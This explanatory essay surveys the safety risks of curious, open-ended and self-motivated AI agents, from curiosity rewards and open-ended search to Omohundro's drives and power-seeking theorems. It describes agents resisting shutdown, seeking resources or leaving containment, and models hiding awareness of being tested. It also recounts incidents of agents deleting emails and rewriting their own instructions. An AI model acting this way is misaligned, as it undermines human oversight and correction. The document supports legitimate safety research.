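# Safety concerns about curious, open-ended and self-motivated AI agents

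## What curious, open-ended and self-motivated agents are

Most machine-learning systems work towards a target that a person set in advance, such as sorting photographs, winning a game or predicting the next word. Since about 1990, a smaller group of researchers has tried to rely less on fixed targets. They build programs that earn reward just for learning something, programs that choose their own tasks, and processes that keep producing new designs for as long as the computer runs. The usual labels for this work are "curious", "self-motivated" and "open-ended". Several of these researchers have warned that such systems may be hard to predict, steer or stop.

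"Curious", "open-ended" and "self-motivated" mean different things, though writers often use the labels together. Curiosity, in the technical sense, is a kind of reward. Open-endedness is a property of a process, and an observer judges it by what the process produces over time. Self-motivation means that an agent (a program that observes its surroundings and acts on them) chooses its own goals. A system can have one of these without the others, so a warning about one may not apply to the others.

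### Curiosity as a reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of a numerical reward. Usually the reward comes from outside, as points in a game or a penalty for hitting a wall. This works badly when outside rewards are rare, because an agent that must cross many rooms before scoring its first point has nothing to learn from on the way. Intrinsic motivation adds a reward that the agent computes from its own learning or surprise. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017), an agent with only this kind of reward made significant progress through the first level of a video game.

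The simplest curiosity reward is prediction error. The agent uses a model of its world to predict what it will observe after each action, and the more wrong the prediction, the larger the reward. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022) explains that this treats the ability to predict as a proxy for understanding, so large errors mark places the agent does not yet understand. The resulting behaviour can look purposeful. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), agents learned to play many Atari games without receiving the games' own rewards. When curious agents controlled both sides of a game of Pong, they learned to keep rallies going, whereas one would expect players rewarded for winning to try to end them.

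The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber published agents rewarded for prediction error in 1990 and changed the reward the following year. *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) sets out the later theory in full. It starts from the idea that any regularity in data allows a shorter description of the data. Newton's law of gravity, for instance, is a short formula that saves many bits in recording how apples and other objects fall. Schmidhuber's agent therefore stores its whole history of actions and observations and keeps trying to compress it. Its reward is compression progress, the number of bits it saves by learning. A separate reinforcement learner looks for actions that will bring more such savings.

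Write h for the history up to and including the latest observation, and C(p, h) for the number of bits that a compressor p needs to describe it. The reward is then

reward = C(old compressor, h) − C(new compressor, h)

Suppose the history took 1,000 bits to describe, and takes 940 after the agent has learned something. The agent's reward is the 60 bits saved. If it finds no more regularity, its next reward is 0, and it does better to look elsewhere.

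The old and new compressors must be compared on the same history. Suppose the old compressor needed 900 bits for the history before the latest observation and 1,000 bits after it, while the new compressor needs 940 bits for the longer history. Comparing 900 with 940 would give −40, and the agent would lose reward for seeing something new even though it had learned from it. As a second precaution, Schmidhuber's *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)* (2010) recommends counting the bits that describe the model itself. Otherwise a model could score perfectly by storing the entire history without finding any pattern in it.

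Working systems only approximate this ideal. Retesting a compressor on an agent's entire history takes more and more computation as that history grows, so Schmidhuber's own programs used only parts of it.

### The noisy television

The two rewards differ most clearly when an agent faces a television showing random static, which no amount of learning can make predictable. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) quantifies the problem in a test world of 30 by 30 cells. In half of them, the agent sees 200 random binary pixels, redrawn at every visit. The best guess for each pixel is one half, which is always off by one half, so the total error can never average less than about √200 × 0.5, or 7.07. With a prediction-error reward, the agent would continue to receive that amount at every visit. In the 450 orderly cells, the same reward shrinks towards zero as the agent learns, so an agent that maximizes it has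 an incentive to stay with the static.

Compression progress gives the opposite result. A thousand bits of pure static still take a thousand bits to store after any amount of study, so the reward is zero, though an agent may need some experience to learn this. A dark room also gives no reward, because its history is so easy to compress that no progress remains to be made. Schmidhuber calls both kinds of data boring. In his more practical illustration, an agent finds red boxes that each hold a new, easily learned pattern and blue boxes that each hold noise. The agent only has to learn the simple policy of opening the next red box.

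*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* tested the trap directly by adding to a maze a television that changed channels at random when the agent acted. Learning slowed drastically, but some agents, given enough time, learned to collect the maze's outside reward consistently. The claim in *Curiosity in Hindsight* that such agents get stuck indefinitely is therefore too strong as a general rule. One partial repair is to make the agent ignore whatever it cannot affect, but *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) recounts that this failed once experimenters gave the agent a remote control.

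### Directed and open-ended search

An agent rewarded for curiosity can run out of things to discover. Schmidhuber notes that in a small enough world, the agent's predictions become perfect and its rewards vanish. Whether it keeps making discoveries depends on the whole process, including the world in which it learns.

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, contrast two ways of searching for a good design. In directed search, which covers most of machine learning, the experimenter writes down an objective and the computer adjusts the design to meet it. In open-ended search, the experimenter has no final target and sets up conditions from which many new and complex things might emerge. The model for open-ended search is biological evolution. Tierra, an early digital imitation of evolution, has self-copying programs compete for computer memory.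 The only goals in Tierra are survival and replication, and parasites evolved there, followed by parasites of those parasites.

POET, the Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer, brought the idea closer to mainstream machine learning. Rui Wang, Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and Kenneth Stanley published it in 2019. The algorithm starts with an easy obstacle course and a simulated walker that learns to cross it. It then alters the course to make new ones, keeps those that are neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers, and trains a walker on each. It occasionally tests walkers on other courses and replaces a course's current walker if another does better. The paper's abstract reports that POET solved many courses that direct optimization could not solve alone and that a designed sequence of steadily harder courses also failed to solve. Walkers often learned skills useful for a hard course on a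 different course, one that someone aiming directly at the hard course would not have tried.

No walker in POET is curious. Each earns its reward for getting across, and the choice of courses belongs to the algorithm around it.

"New and interesting" is a loose standard, and Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, try to tighten it. They imagine a system that produces a sequence of artifacts (designs, programs, game strategies) and an observer who tries to predict them. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error on artifact number T after seeing the first t, and let E stand for the average over chance. The system is open-ended for that observer if two conditions hold:

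Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

Learnability: for every T and every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

In words, an observer who stops learning at any point will always meet something harder to predict later, but further study improves the observer's predictions. For example, a student who has examined ten aircraft designs might expect an error of 5 when predicting the twentieth. Novelty requires that her expected error be larger, say 8, for some later design, perhaps the fortieth, if she has still studied only those ten. Learnability requires that her expected error on the twentieth fall below 5 once she has examined fifteen.

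Hughes and colleagues use a system that designs aircraft to show that open-endedness depends on the observer. A mouse may find every design novel but cannot learn the principles behind any of them. A student of aerospace engineering finds the designs both new and learnable, so the system is open-ended for her. A superintelligent alien understands the designs but may find nothing new in them. Hughes and colleagues hold that, for safety purposes, the relevant observer is a human being.

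Hughes and colleagues' definition also rules out the noisy television. An observer soon learns the statistics of plain static, after which it gets no harder to predict, so it isn't novel. If someone keeps switching the set to arbitrary new channels, each may be surprising, but seeing the earlier ones doesn't help the observer predict the next, so the sequence isn't learnable. The definition closely resembles compression progress, since both depend on what an observer can still learn. But Schmidhuber's compressor is part of the agent, and its progress is the agent's reward. In Hughes and colleagues' definition, the observer is outside the system, which doesn't have to gain anything from what the observer learns.

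AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, can therefore count as open-ended in their account without being curious. During training, it kept finding strategies that were new to human experts, who could study its play and do better against it. But it played only to win a game that someone else had chosen, and it could not have discovered anything outside Go.

A weakness of the definition is that it applies to every future time, which no finite experiment can check. Hughes and colleagues deal with this by allowing a time horizon. Their example is AdA, an agent trained in a simulated 3D world with 25 billion possible task variants. Novelty began to level off after about a month of training, so AdA was open-ended for about a month.

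### Agents that choose their own goals

A curiosity reward is not enough to make an agent self-motivated in the sense used here. A simple agent rewarded for prediction errors may just drift towards whatever surprises it, without ever setting itself a target. A robot can also have some choice of goals without a curiosity reward, for example if it picks each target at random from a list and practises until it succeeds.

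Schmidhuber's 1997 system comes closer to having both. In it, two opposing programs propose experiments to each other, in the form of small algorithms, and bet on the outcomes. If one program accepts the other's bet, the system runs the experiment and the loser transfers reward to the winner. Each program therefore gains by finding a regularity that its opponent has not learned. The programs come up with the experiments themselves, but the designer still sets the rule that rewards a won bet.

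A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is one that it pursues because it helps to reach another goal. In the standard example, which Ecoffet and colleagues use, a machine's final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and taking over the planet's resources is an instrumental goal.

Curiosity can be an instrumental goal or a final one. Schmidhuber argues that an ideal learner would find out for itself whether exploring helps with its outside tasks, in which case curiosity is instrumental. He builds in a reward for compression progress because real machines have too little computing time to rediscover the value of exploring from scratch. If the agent has no outside reward, compression progress is the nearest thing it has to a final goal.

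### AI-generating algorithms and Recursive Superintelligence

The most ambitious use of open-ended search is to produce general AI, meaning AI roughly as smart as humans or smarter. Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, sets this against what he calls the manual approach, in which researchers invent the components of intelligence one at a time and hope that somebody will eventually fit them together. His partial list of components runs to dozens of entries, and intrinsic motivation is just one of them. An AI-generating algorithm, or AI-GA, would learn the components instead. Clune's plan rests on three pillars:

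1. The algorithm learns architectures, that is, how to lay out and connect the parts of a neural network.
2. It learns the learning algorithms, the rules by which a network changes with experience.
3. It generates the environments in which agents learn. POET was a first step here, and Clune considers this pillar the hardest and least understood.

Clune offers two reasons for expecting this to work. The first is that learned solutions have tended to replace hand-made ones in machine learning, as happened in computer vision around 2012. The second is that Darwinian evolution, a very simple algorithm, has already produced human intelligence. The second reason is limited evidence, because evolution used more computation than anyone can match, and Clune concedes that it is an open question how to get the same result with far less. He thought the AI-GA path was more likely than the manual one to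 succeed first, though he was highly uncertain, and the same paper discusses its particular dangers.

In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, Clune writes that he recently co-founded Recursive Superintelligence to work on self-improving AI, which he treats as another name for AI-generating algorithms. The founding team also includes Tim Rocktäschel, who co-wrote the definition by Hughes and colleagues, according to Crowdfund Insider's *AI Startup Recursive Superintelligence Secures $650M*. When the company came into public view in May 2026, it had $650 million in funding, a $4.65 billion valuation, fewer than 30 employees and no product, according to The Next Web's *A four-month-old startup just raised $650 million* (2026). SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the company's first priority is to build a model that can improve its own code, and that it also plans guardrails against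 risky output.

In July Amazon (2026) announced a $410 million, multi-year agreement to supply Recursive with cloud computing. By then Recursive's automated research system had set new records on three benchmarks, including the NanoGPT Speedrun, a race to train a small language model as fast as possible. Amazon describes the work as an open-ended process in which the system proposes ideas, tests them and uses the results to choose its next experiment. Because a benchmark has a fixed score, these records show that the system is good at directed search, but not whether it can keep producing discoveries that are both new and learnable to a human observer.

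Like Recursive, OpenAI and Anthropic are working to build self-improving AI, even as they warn of its dangers, according to *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026).

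## Why open-ended search may be hard to control

In the paper that proposed AI-generating algorithms (AI-GAs), Clune also describes dangers he considers particular to them. The largest, in his view, is that an AI-GA is by definition an attempt to start a runaway process that ends in intelligence greater than ours. Researchers might run an incomplete version with little result, add one missing ingredient, and find that the same amount of computation suddenly achieves far more. Clune thinks this is unlikely to happen soon and expects signs of progress beforehand. But he thinks the jump could come before anyone believed an AI-GA was close, and that the first person to build one might realize it only afterwards. He gives no example of such a jump in an existing system.

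Clune also expects people to have less control over an AI's values when a process generates the AI than when engineers assemble it piece by piece. An experimenter who copies the competitive conditions of life on Earth may, without intending or foreseeing it, produce agents that are violent, jealous or deceptive, because those traits help agents survive in such conditions. If fierce competition were the faster way to general AI, or if people believed it was, some organizations would have a reason to use it despite the risk.

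Clune's point about opacity is weaker. An AI-GA would probably produce a very large network that nobody designed, so people would understand it less well than a machine they had built themselves. But researchers already struggle to understand ordinary networks, and Clune concedes that the extra obscurity of larger ones may make no practical difference.

The remaining concern is that the agents themselves might suffer. Unlike the other dangers, this one would remain even if people controlled the process perfectly. Animals suffered enormously during the evolution that led to human intelligence, and a simulation that imitates that history might repeat the suffering. Clune asks whether researchers should ban algorithms of this kind, or how they should weigh the suffering of virtual agents against the benefits of general AI, and leaves both questions open. He raises them because the harm would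 be so great, and compares the situation to a 1% chance that an asteroid will end civilization.

### Three levels of incentive

Clune's worry about values assumes that a designer can set up a search with one aim and get agents that pursue another. Ecoffet and colleagues explain how this could happen by distinguishing three levels. The ideal objective is what the experimenter wants, including that the result be harmless. The explicit incentives are the selection pressure or reward that drives the search. The agent incentives are what the resulting agents pursue.

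In directed search, the explicit incentive usually translates the ideal objective directly. Someone who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. Even a direct translation can go wrong, as when a robot vacuum rewarded for collecting dirt punctures its own bag so it can collect the same dirt forever. In open-ended search, the incentive barely resembles the objective. An experimenter who wants intelligence might set up a competition to survive and hope that intelligence emerges from it. Ecoffet and colleagues compare designing such incentives to regulating an economy or allocating research funds.

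They then treat biological evolution as if someone had run it to produce beneficial general intelligence. The explicit incentive was to survive and reproduce, which has no obvious connection with intelligence or benefit. A world of only bacteria would have satisfied that incentive while completely failing to meet the ideal objective.

In human evolution, the agent incentives are the drives people actually feel, such as hunger and sexual desire. These drives helped our ancestors reproduce, but they are not a desire to have as many descendants as possible. When circumstances changed, the same drives had different results. People use birth control, and Ecoffet and colleagues note that in rich countries more people die from obesity or drug addiction than from starvation. Likewise, an AI agent's drives could make it behave well in the simulation that produced it but badly outside it.

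Ecoffet and colleagues argue that the gap between evolution's incentive and human desires was a good thing, whereas much work on AI safety treats any such gap as a fault to repair. Reason evolved because it helped people survive, but people then used it to question their own desires and build institutions with other ends. They argue that a society that ruthlessly maximized reproduction would discard love, justice and creativity as inefficient. On this view, nearly everything of moral worth came from humans going beyond the incentive that had produced them.

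Strict alignment and open-ended search may conflict. The usual argument for strict alignment uses the paperclip maximizer, an agent that could understand how trivial its goal is and would still pursue it. The proposed remedy is to choose the right goal and make sure the agent keeps to it. But in an open-ended search, the explicit incentive is only a proxy for what the designer wants, so a strictly aligned agent would keep pursuing the proxy. An agent that could move beyond the proxy might do better, as humans arguably did.

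Humans are a single case of a species coming to pursue things other than reproduction, and we are judging our own case. We value love and justice, so it isn't surprising that we approve of where this departure led. Another species that had escaped its incentives might approve just as warmly of something we would find horrible. The human record is also mixed, since the same departure made room for both justice and drug addiction.

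Humans would set the incentives for AI, whereas in the evolutionary analogy they are the agents that stopped following the incentives. AI agents that did the same might abandon human interests too. The hopeful version of the analogy requires agents to move from the explicit incentives towards the ideal objective, but nothing in the evolutionary story favours that direction over any other.

Ecoffet and colleagues suggest that if moral realism is true, meaning that some moral claims are objectively correct, capable agents may be more likely to reason their way to the same moral judgements as humans. They acknowledge that moral realism is disputed. Even if it is true, an agent might recognize a moral fact and not act on it, just as the paperclip maximizer recognizes that its goal is trivial but still pursues it. Evolution is therefore much better evidence that the three levels can diverge than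 that the outcome will be good when they do.

### Evidence from breeding and ecology

Ecoffet and colleagues collect mixed evidence from nature on whether people can steer an open-ended process. Breeders turned wolves into dogs, and an experiment with foxes produced tame animals in only 30 generations. But cane toads released in Australia caused severe ecological damage without affecting the problem they were meant to solve, and "killer bees" came from an attempt to increase honey production.

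The successes and failures differ in how much control people kept. The fox breeders could examine the animals in each generation and choose which would reproduce. The people who released the toads made one decision and had little control over what followed. A computer search that tests millions of candidates without anyone choosing the parents looks more like the toad release. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest that a learned model of human preferences might guide the search at that scale, which would restore some of the breeder's control if the model were accurate. But it may be much harder to tell what an artificial agent is pursuing than to tell whether a fox is tame.

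### Two experiments

The biologist Stephen Jay Gould argued in *Wonderful Life* (1989) that human-level intelligence would probably not arise again if evolution started over. Ecoffet and colleagues propose a similar test for open-ended search, which a computer can rerun. They would run a search for a fixed time, copy its state, and continue the copies with different random numbers. If the copies produce similar results, their shared history largely determines the outcome, and designers have some hope of predicting it. If the results differ widely, testing the safety of one copy would reveal little about the others.

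Researchers had studied how chance and history affect digital evolution before this proposal. In *Origin of life in a digital microcosm* (2017), many different self-copying programs could become the ancestor of a population, but in most populations the ancestor was one of only three programs or their near relatives. The winner was therefore fairly predictable, although a population's later evolution still depended heavily on which program had founded it. *Identifying potentiating events in evolutionary search using replay experiments* (2026) uses replays to look for the earlier events that made a later result more likely. Nobody seems to have published the experiment as a safety test, with a modern open-ended system such as POET and a measure of whether all the copies remain safe.

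The other experiment would test whether a search can find wanted designs without ever evaluating forbidden ones. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest using MAP-Elites, an algorithm that divides possible solutions into kinds and keeps the best one it has found of each. The experimenter would supply lists of wanted and forbidden kinds. The algorithm would have to find high-scoring solutions of every wanted kind but never find one of a forbidden kind. In a simpler version, a search would collect as many new robot behaviours as possible without ever trying one that crashes the robot into a wall.

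Open-ended search may be hard to control because it is difficult to know that a design is dangerous before trying it. Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, writes that a search would seemingly need one of three things to learn this: an accurate model of the world that reliably identifies catastrophes, labelled data covering every cause of danger, or practice under an overseer who blocks unsafe actions. The first two require someone to know the dangers already, and a search for novelty is likely to move beyond familiar designs. Nature has partial solutions. Lehman points out that animals evolved fear alongside curiosity, and people often imagine the result of a new strategy before trying it.

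The closest work to this experiment may be the "Safe MAP-Elites" method in *Guided Safe Shooting* (2022). It tests small neural networks as controllers, and when two of them produce the same kind of behaviour, it keeps the one with the lower safety cost, using reward only to break ties. The method therefore favours safer controllers among those it has already evaluated, but it doesn't avoid evaluating unsafe ones. That may be good enough for a robot evaluated in an accurate simulation, where a crash harms nobody. It would not be enough for a search that might discover a dangerous pathogen, because the discovery itself would be hazardous. As with forking, nobody seems to have run the experiment that Ecoffet and colleagues describe.

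### Understanding what the search has made

If people cannot keep dangerous designs out of a search, they might still inspect what it produces before using it. Interpretability research tries to work out what a network is doing, and why, from its internal activity. Open-ended search makes this harder because it may produce entirely new architectures. Evolution, for example, produced the brain, which neuroscientists have still not reverse-engineered. Ecoffet and colleagues therefore hoped for methods that would interpret new architectures automatically.

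Six years later, researchers have made progress on automation but not on complete understanding. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's team has shifted from its long-term aim of fully explaining how neural networks work to research likely to help safety work within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so their written reasoning may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Lindsey writes that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly. Google DeepMind's team described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

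Translating a model's internal activity into ordinary language has worked better. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains one language model to describe an internal state in words and another to reconstruct the state from that description. If the reconstruction is accurate, the description must contain much of the information in the state. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

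This is a kind of automatic interpretability, but it doesn't yet meet the need that Ecoffet and colleagues had in mind. Both models that do the translating begin as copies of the model under study. This works because that model can already read and write, but an open-ended search might produce an agent that has no language.

Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* offers a more hopeful working hypothesis, that people can understand most individual neurons even in very large models. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image network. Cammarata finds that with ordinary improvements to the architecture, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer become easy to interpret. If he is right, legibility depends partly on architecture, so an open-ended search could drift towards illegible designs, but its designers could also try to select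 for legible ones.

### When people can no longer follow

Hughes and colleagues divide the risks of open-ended AI into five areas, which follow knowledge as it passes between machines and people:

1. **What the AI creates and does.** New knowledge can serve harmful uses as well as good ones, and the danger grows if the system also acts in the world.
2. **Whether humans understand it.** People cannot oversee inventions whose significance they don't grasp.
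3. **Whether humans can guide it.** An open-ended system often has no well-defined objective to adjust, and it is unpredictable by design. It would need to draw people's attention to important surprises.
4. **Whether society can adapt.** Institutions may have to respond quickly to inventions that nobody expected, and feedback loops could cause sudden failures like the flash crashes of financial markets.
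5. **What emerges from the whole.** Safe parts may combine badly. Two open-ended systems might even interact in such a way that both stop making discoveries.

One argument about human understanding seems to bring safety and progress together. It relies on a definition under which an open-ended system must produce things its observer can learn from. If the system's inventions become too complex for people to follow, people can no longer learn from them, and the system is no longer open-ended to those people. Anyone who wants an open-ended system in this sense therefore has to keep people able to follow it.

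The conclusion is true by definition, but it doesn't stop anyone from building systems that people can't learn from. An aircraft company could profit from a system whose designs fly well even if no engineer could learn anything from them. The system would just no longer count as "open-ended for humans". Hughes and colleagues note that a superhuman AI might judge itself to be open-ended after humans had stopped finding it so. Its discoveries would then continue without human oversight, which is the situation most in need of prevention. Their argument gives a good reason to want systems that teach people as they go, and they suggest designing for that. But it doesn't show that developers will choose such designs when less comprehensible ones are cheaper or more capable.

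### Safety checks that expire

Even an inspector who understands everything so far has a problem if the system keeps changing. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, express it in symbols, building on the definition by Hughes and colleagues. Let M(t) be what an observer has learned from the system's first t outputs, and let h(T) be the harm that output number T does. The observer's estimate at time t of the risk from that output is

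R(t, T) = E[h(T) given M(t)]

The observer accepts an output if this estimate is no higher than some limit ε. The safety check fails to carry over if there are times t < T < T′ for which

R(t, T) ≤ ε and R(t, T′) > ε

Suppose the limit on expected harm is 1. An inspector who has studied ten designs might estimate the expected harm of the eleventh at 0.2 and that of the hundredth at 3. Approving the system based only on the estimate for the eleventh would then be a mistake.

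The inspector estimates both numbers in the formula at the same moment, so she could catch this mistake by looking further ahead. The error is harder to catch if she also wrongly puts the hundredth design at 0.2. Novelty makes such errors easier to make, because an open-ended system always has later outputs that she can predict less well.

The formula shows that a check can stop being valid over time, but not how likely this is. Novelty also doesn't imply harm by itself, since a program could compose surprising music forever without hurting anyone. Sheth and colleagues give a similar formula for alignment with human values, but acknowledge that it doesn't follow from novelty and learnability alone.

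This argument is a reason to check repeatedly rather than once. Sheth and colleagues propose automatic monitors that need little computing power and pass doubtful outputs on to more capable reviewers. They also propose a "complexity budget" that limits how much each output may differ from the last. People could hardly review every output themselves. FunSearch, a system that writes programs, for example, took about a million iterations to find one useful new method for packing items into bins.

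A budget of this kind would slow the search down. Sheth and colleagues claim that such trade-offs are unavoidable because speed, novelty and safety form a trilemma, in which improving any two necessarily makes the third worse. This is plausible while methods stay fixed. If reviewers can examine only 100 designs a day, a system that produces 1,000 a day must wait, stick to designs that need little review, or release some unexamined. But a monitor that reviewed 1,000 designs a day as carefully as people now review 100 would allow more speed with no loss of novelty or safety. Sheth and colleagues do not prove that such improvements are impossible, so it is better to treat the trade-off as a limit of today's tools.

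Their evidence comes mainly from OpenClaw, an AI agent that can work in a user's email inbox and other software. It reportedly passed 300,000 users within 60 days of launch. Its registry of add-on skills grew to more than 5,400, and a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in the registry. These figures show that OpenClaw grew faster than its security, which also happens with software that doesn't invent anything.

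Sheth and colleagues relay two incidents. In one, a user had told an OpenClaw agent to ask for confirmation before acting. When the agent's working memory filled up, the software compressed the contents and lost the instruction, and the agent began deleting the user's emails. The user couldn't stop it remotely. In the other, an agent scheduled a nightly job that added new behavioural instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks.

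Neither agent was searching for novelty. The first carried on with its task after losing a safety instruction, which could happen to an agent with no creative purpose. The second is more relevant to the argument, because an inspection of its configuration file on the first day would have been out of date by the next. Sheth and colleagues present such agents as precursors of open-ended AI. The incidents are good evidence that long-running agents can escape their instructions, but only weak evidence about what open-ended search would add to that risk.

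### A difference of degree

That weakness is relevant to a broader objection, which Rohin Shah raised when he summarized the paper by Ecoffet and colleagues in Alignment Newsletter's *Newsletter #115*. Shah expected safety work for open-ended search to be very similar to safety work for general AI built by deep reinforcement learning, with problems that were harder but not different in kind. One commenter was inclined to agree and wondered whether there were any distinctive features.

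Sheth and colleagues argue that conventional safety work usually assumes a fixed objective, a bounded task and a model that changes little after testing. But they also place AI systems on a continuum from static to fully open-ended, and accept that many of the same risks appear in weaker form in less open-ended systems. Hughes and colleagues' list includes agents that learn the wrong goal and agents that exploit a badly written one, both familiar problems in ordinary reinforcement learning. So Shah seems largely right about which problems need solving.

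Even differences of degree between open-ended and directed search can take away remedies that people rely on. When a directed search produces bad behaviour, an engineer can often correct the objective and train again. In an open-ended search, the objective never described the desired behaviour, so the engineer has to change the conditions and see what results. Testing before release is also less informative if the system keeps changing afterwards. The same is true of an agent that rewrites its own instructions, whether or not anyone calls it open-ended.

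Shah was particularly interested in how environments shape the agents trained in them, and asked what kind of environment would make agents risk-averse. An answer would also help with ordinary reinforcement learning, but it matters more in open-ended search, where the designer has few other ways to influence the agents.

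## Whether a curious agent would seek power and resist shutdown

Capable agents might develop some tendencies whatever environment produced them. Steve Omohundro made the best-known case for this in *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), arguing that almost any goal gives an advanced agent reasons to protect itself and gather resources. If so, even a goal as harmless as learning would give an agent those reasons.

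### Omohundro's argument

Omohundro's example is a robot that only aims to play good chess. By an intelligent system he means one that takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal, whatever the goal and however engineers built the system. The transcript of his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) goes through the steps:

1. **Self-improvement.** A better algorithm helps in every later game, so a robot that can change its own software or hardware has a strong reason to do so.
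2. **Clear goals.** A careless change might alter the robot's goal and spoil everything afterwards. The robot therefore has reason to study itself and to write its goal down as a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is. It also has reason to remove inconsistencies. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis would travel in circles and gain nothing.
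3. **Protecting the utility function.** If a book-loving agent acquired the goal of burning books, it would work against its original goal. Judged by that goal, the change is one to prevent.
4. **Self-protection.** A robot that is off plays no chess.
5. **Acquiring resources.** Space, time, energy and matter help with almost any goal, and nothing in the goal of playing chess counts harm to others as a cost.

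These are all instrumental goals. The robot needs no fear of death and no taste for power.

Omohundro calls these tendencies drives because they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted", and he wants designers to plan for them. But he doubts that simple prohibitions would work, since a system forbidden to edit its own code might build a second program to do the forbidden computation.

The third step has the most exceptions. Omohundro notes that an agent might deter attacks by adopting a desire for revenge, even when taking it would leave the agent worse off, and letting its rivals know. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized the argument mathematically in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and found that self-modification is harmless only if the agent anticipates its effects and judges them by its current utility function. Otherwise the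 agent might switch to a goal that is easier to achieve.

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler object that rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals, because once it has dropped a goal, failing to serve that goal is no longer a mistake. Their objection is about what counts as irrational, and a machine built to rank possible futures by its current goal would still tend to protect that goal.

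### An agent whose final goal is learning

The argument carries over easily from chess to learning. As an illustration, suppose that an agent gains 1 bit of compression progress at every step and discounts the future by 0.9. A bit at the next step then counts as 0.9 now, and a bit at the step after that as 0.81. Staying on is worth

1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 bits

Shutdown is worth 0, so the agent has a reason to avoid it. If doubling its computing power would double its learning, staying on would be worth 20 bits instead of 10. The agent would gain even if it had to stop learning for six steps to obtain the extra computer, because 20 bits delayed by six steps are still worth about 10.6 now.

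An agent with a discount factor of 0 values only the current step, so it loses nothing if someone switches it off afterwards. The argument therefore applies only to agents that plan ahead. They must also know that shutdown is possible and have some way to prevent it.

Whether an agent resists shutdown also depends on the value of shutdown relative to staying on. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) shows that an idealized agent seeks death if its rewards are negative and avoids it if they are positive. If each step in the example also carried an energy penalty of 2 bits, staying on would be worth −10 and shutdown would be the better choice. Compression progress is normally positive or zero, so an agent with no other reward would usually have a reason to stay on.

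A designer could try to counteract the drive by crediting the agent with 10 bits at shutdown, which would make it indifferent to being shut down. A credit of 12 bits would give it a reason to provoke a shutdown, and if it later doubled its computing power, 10 bits would no longer be enough. The designer would have to keep adjusting the credit to match what the agent could expect to learn by staying on, which is hard to estimate for an agent that keeps discovering things.

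A chess robot can keep playing in the same room forever, but a curious agent can run out of things to learn in a small world. If its learning halves at each step, remaining switched on is worth only 1/(1 − 0.45), or about 1.8 bits. The agent then has less reason to resist shutdown where it is, but much to gain from leaving containment and reaching somewhere new.

### Counting the goals that favour staying on

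Omohundro's argument is informal, but *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a related result about agents that act optimally. The paper defines power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Its agent moves among a finite number of states, and a reward function assigns each state a number.

Suppose the agent can end up permanently in any of four states, one of which is shutdown. If it cares only about its long-run average reward, it will head for the state with the highest reward. If each state is equally likely to be the best, the agent will avoid shutdown under three out of four goals.

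The proof swaps rewards between states. Of the 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four states, shutdown has the highest reward in six and another state does in the other 18. With 100 possible end states, shutdown would be best in only 1% of the assignments.

Turner and colleagues apply this to Pac-Man. If a ghost catches the player, the game enters a single "game over" state, whereas a living player can still reach thousands of other states. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most are unlike the game's own score. From results like this, they conjecture, but do not prove, that very patient optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

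The theorem fits a curious agent poorly. It assumes that a state always gives the same reward, whereas a curiosity reward shrinks as the agent learns. It is also meant for cases where we don't know the agent's goal. If we know that an agent values only learning, we don't need to count other goals to see that it has a reason to avoid shutdown, because an agent that is off learns nothing. The theorem is more relevant to a self-motivated agent that comes out of an open-ended search with goals that nobody chose.

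### Optimal agents and trained agents

Training rarely produces an optimal policy, a rule for choosing actions that no other rule could beat. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this but expect their main conclusions to carry over. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes two later extensions of their work. Turner and Tadepalli cover a broader class of decision rules, and Krakovna and Kramar argue that an agent that has learned a goal in training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation.

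Turner himself has since raised a deeper objection, arguing that trained policies do not optimize reward. Reward changes an agent's behaviour during training, but it need not become what the agent pursues. Ecoffet and colleagues similarly describe how agent incentives can differ from explicit incentives. An agent trained on compression progress might come to value learning, or it might just acquire a habit of opening unfamiliar doors, which would give it no reason to resist shutdown. We can't predict which will happen from the reward alone.

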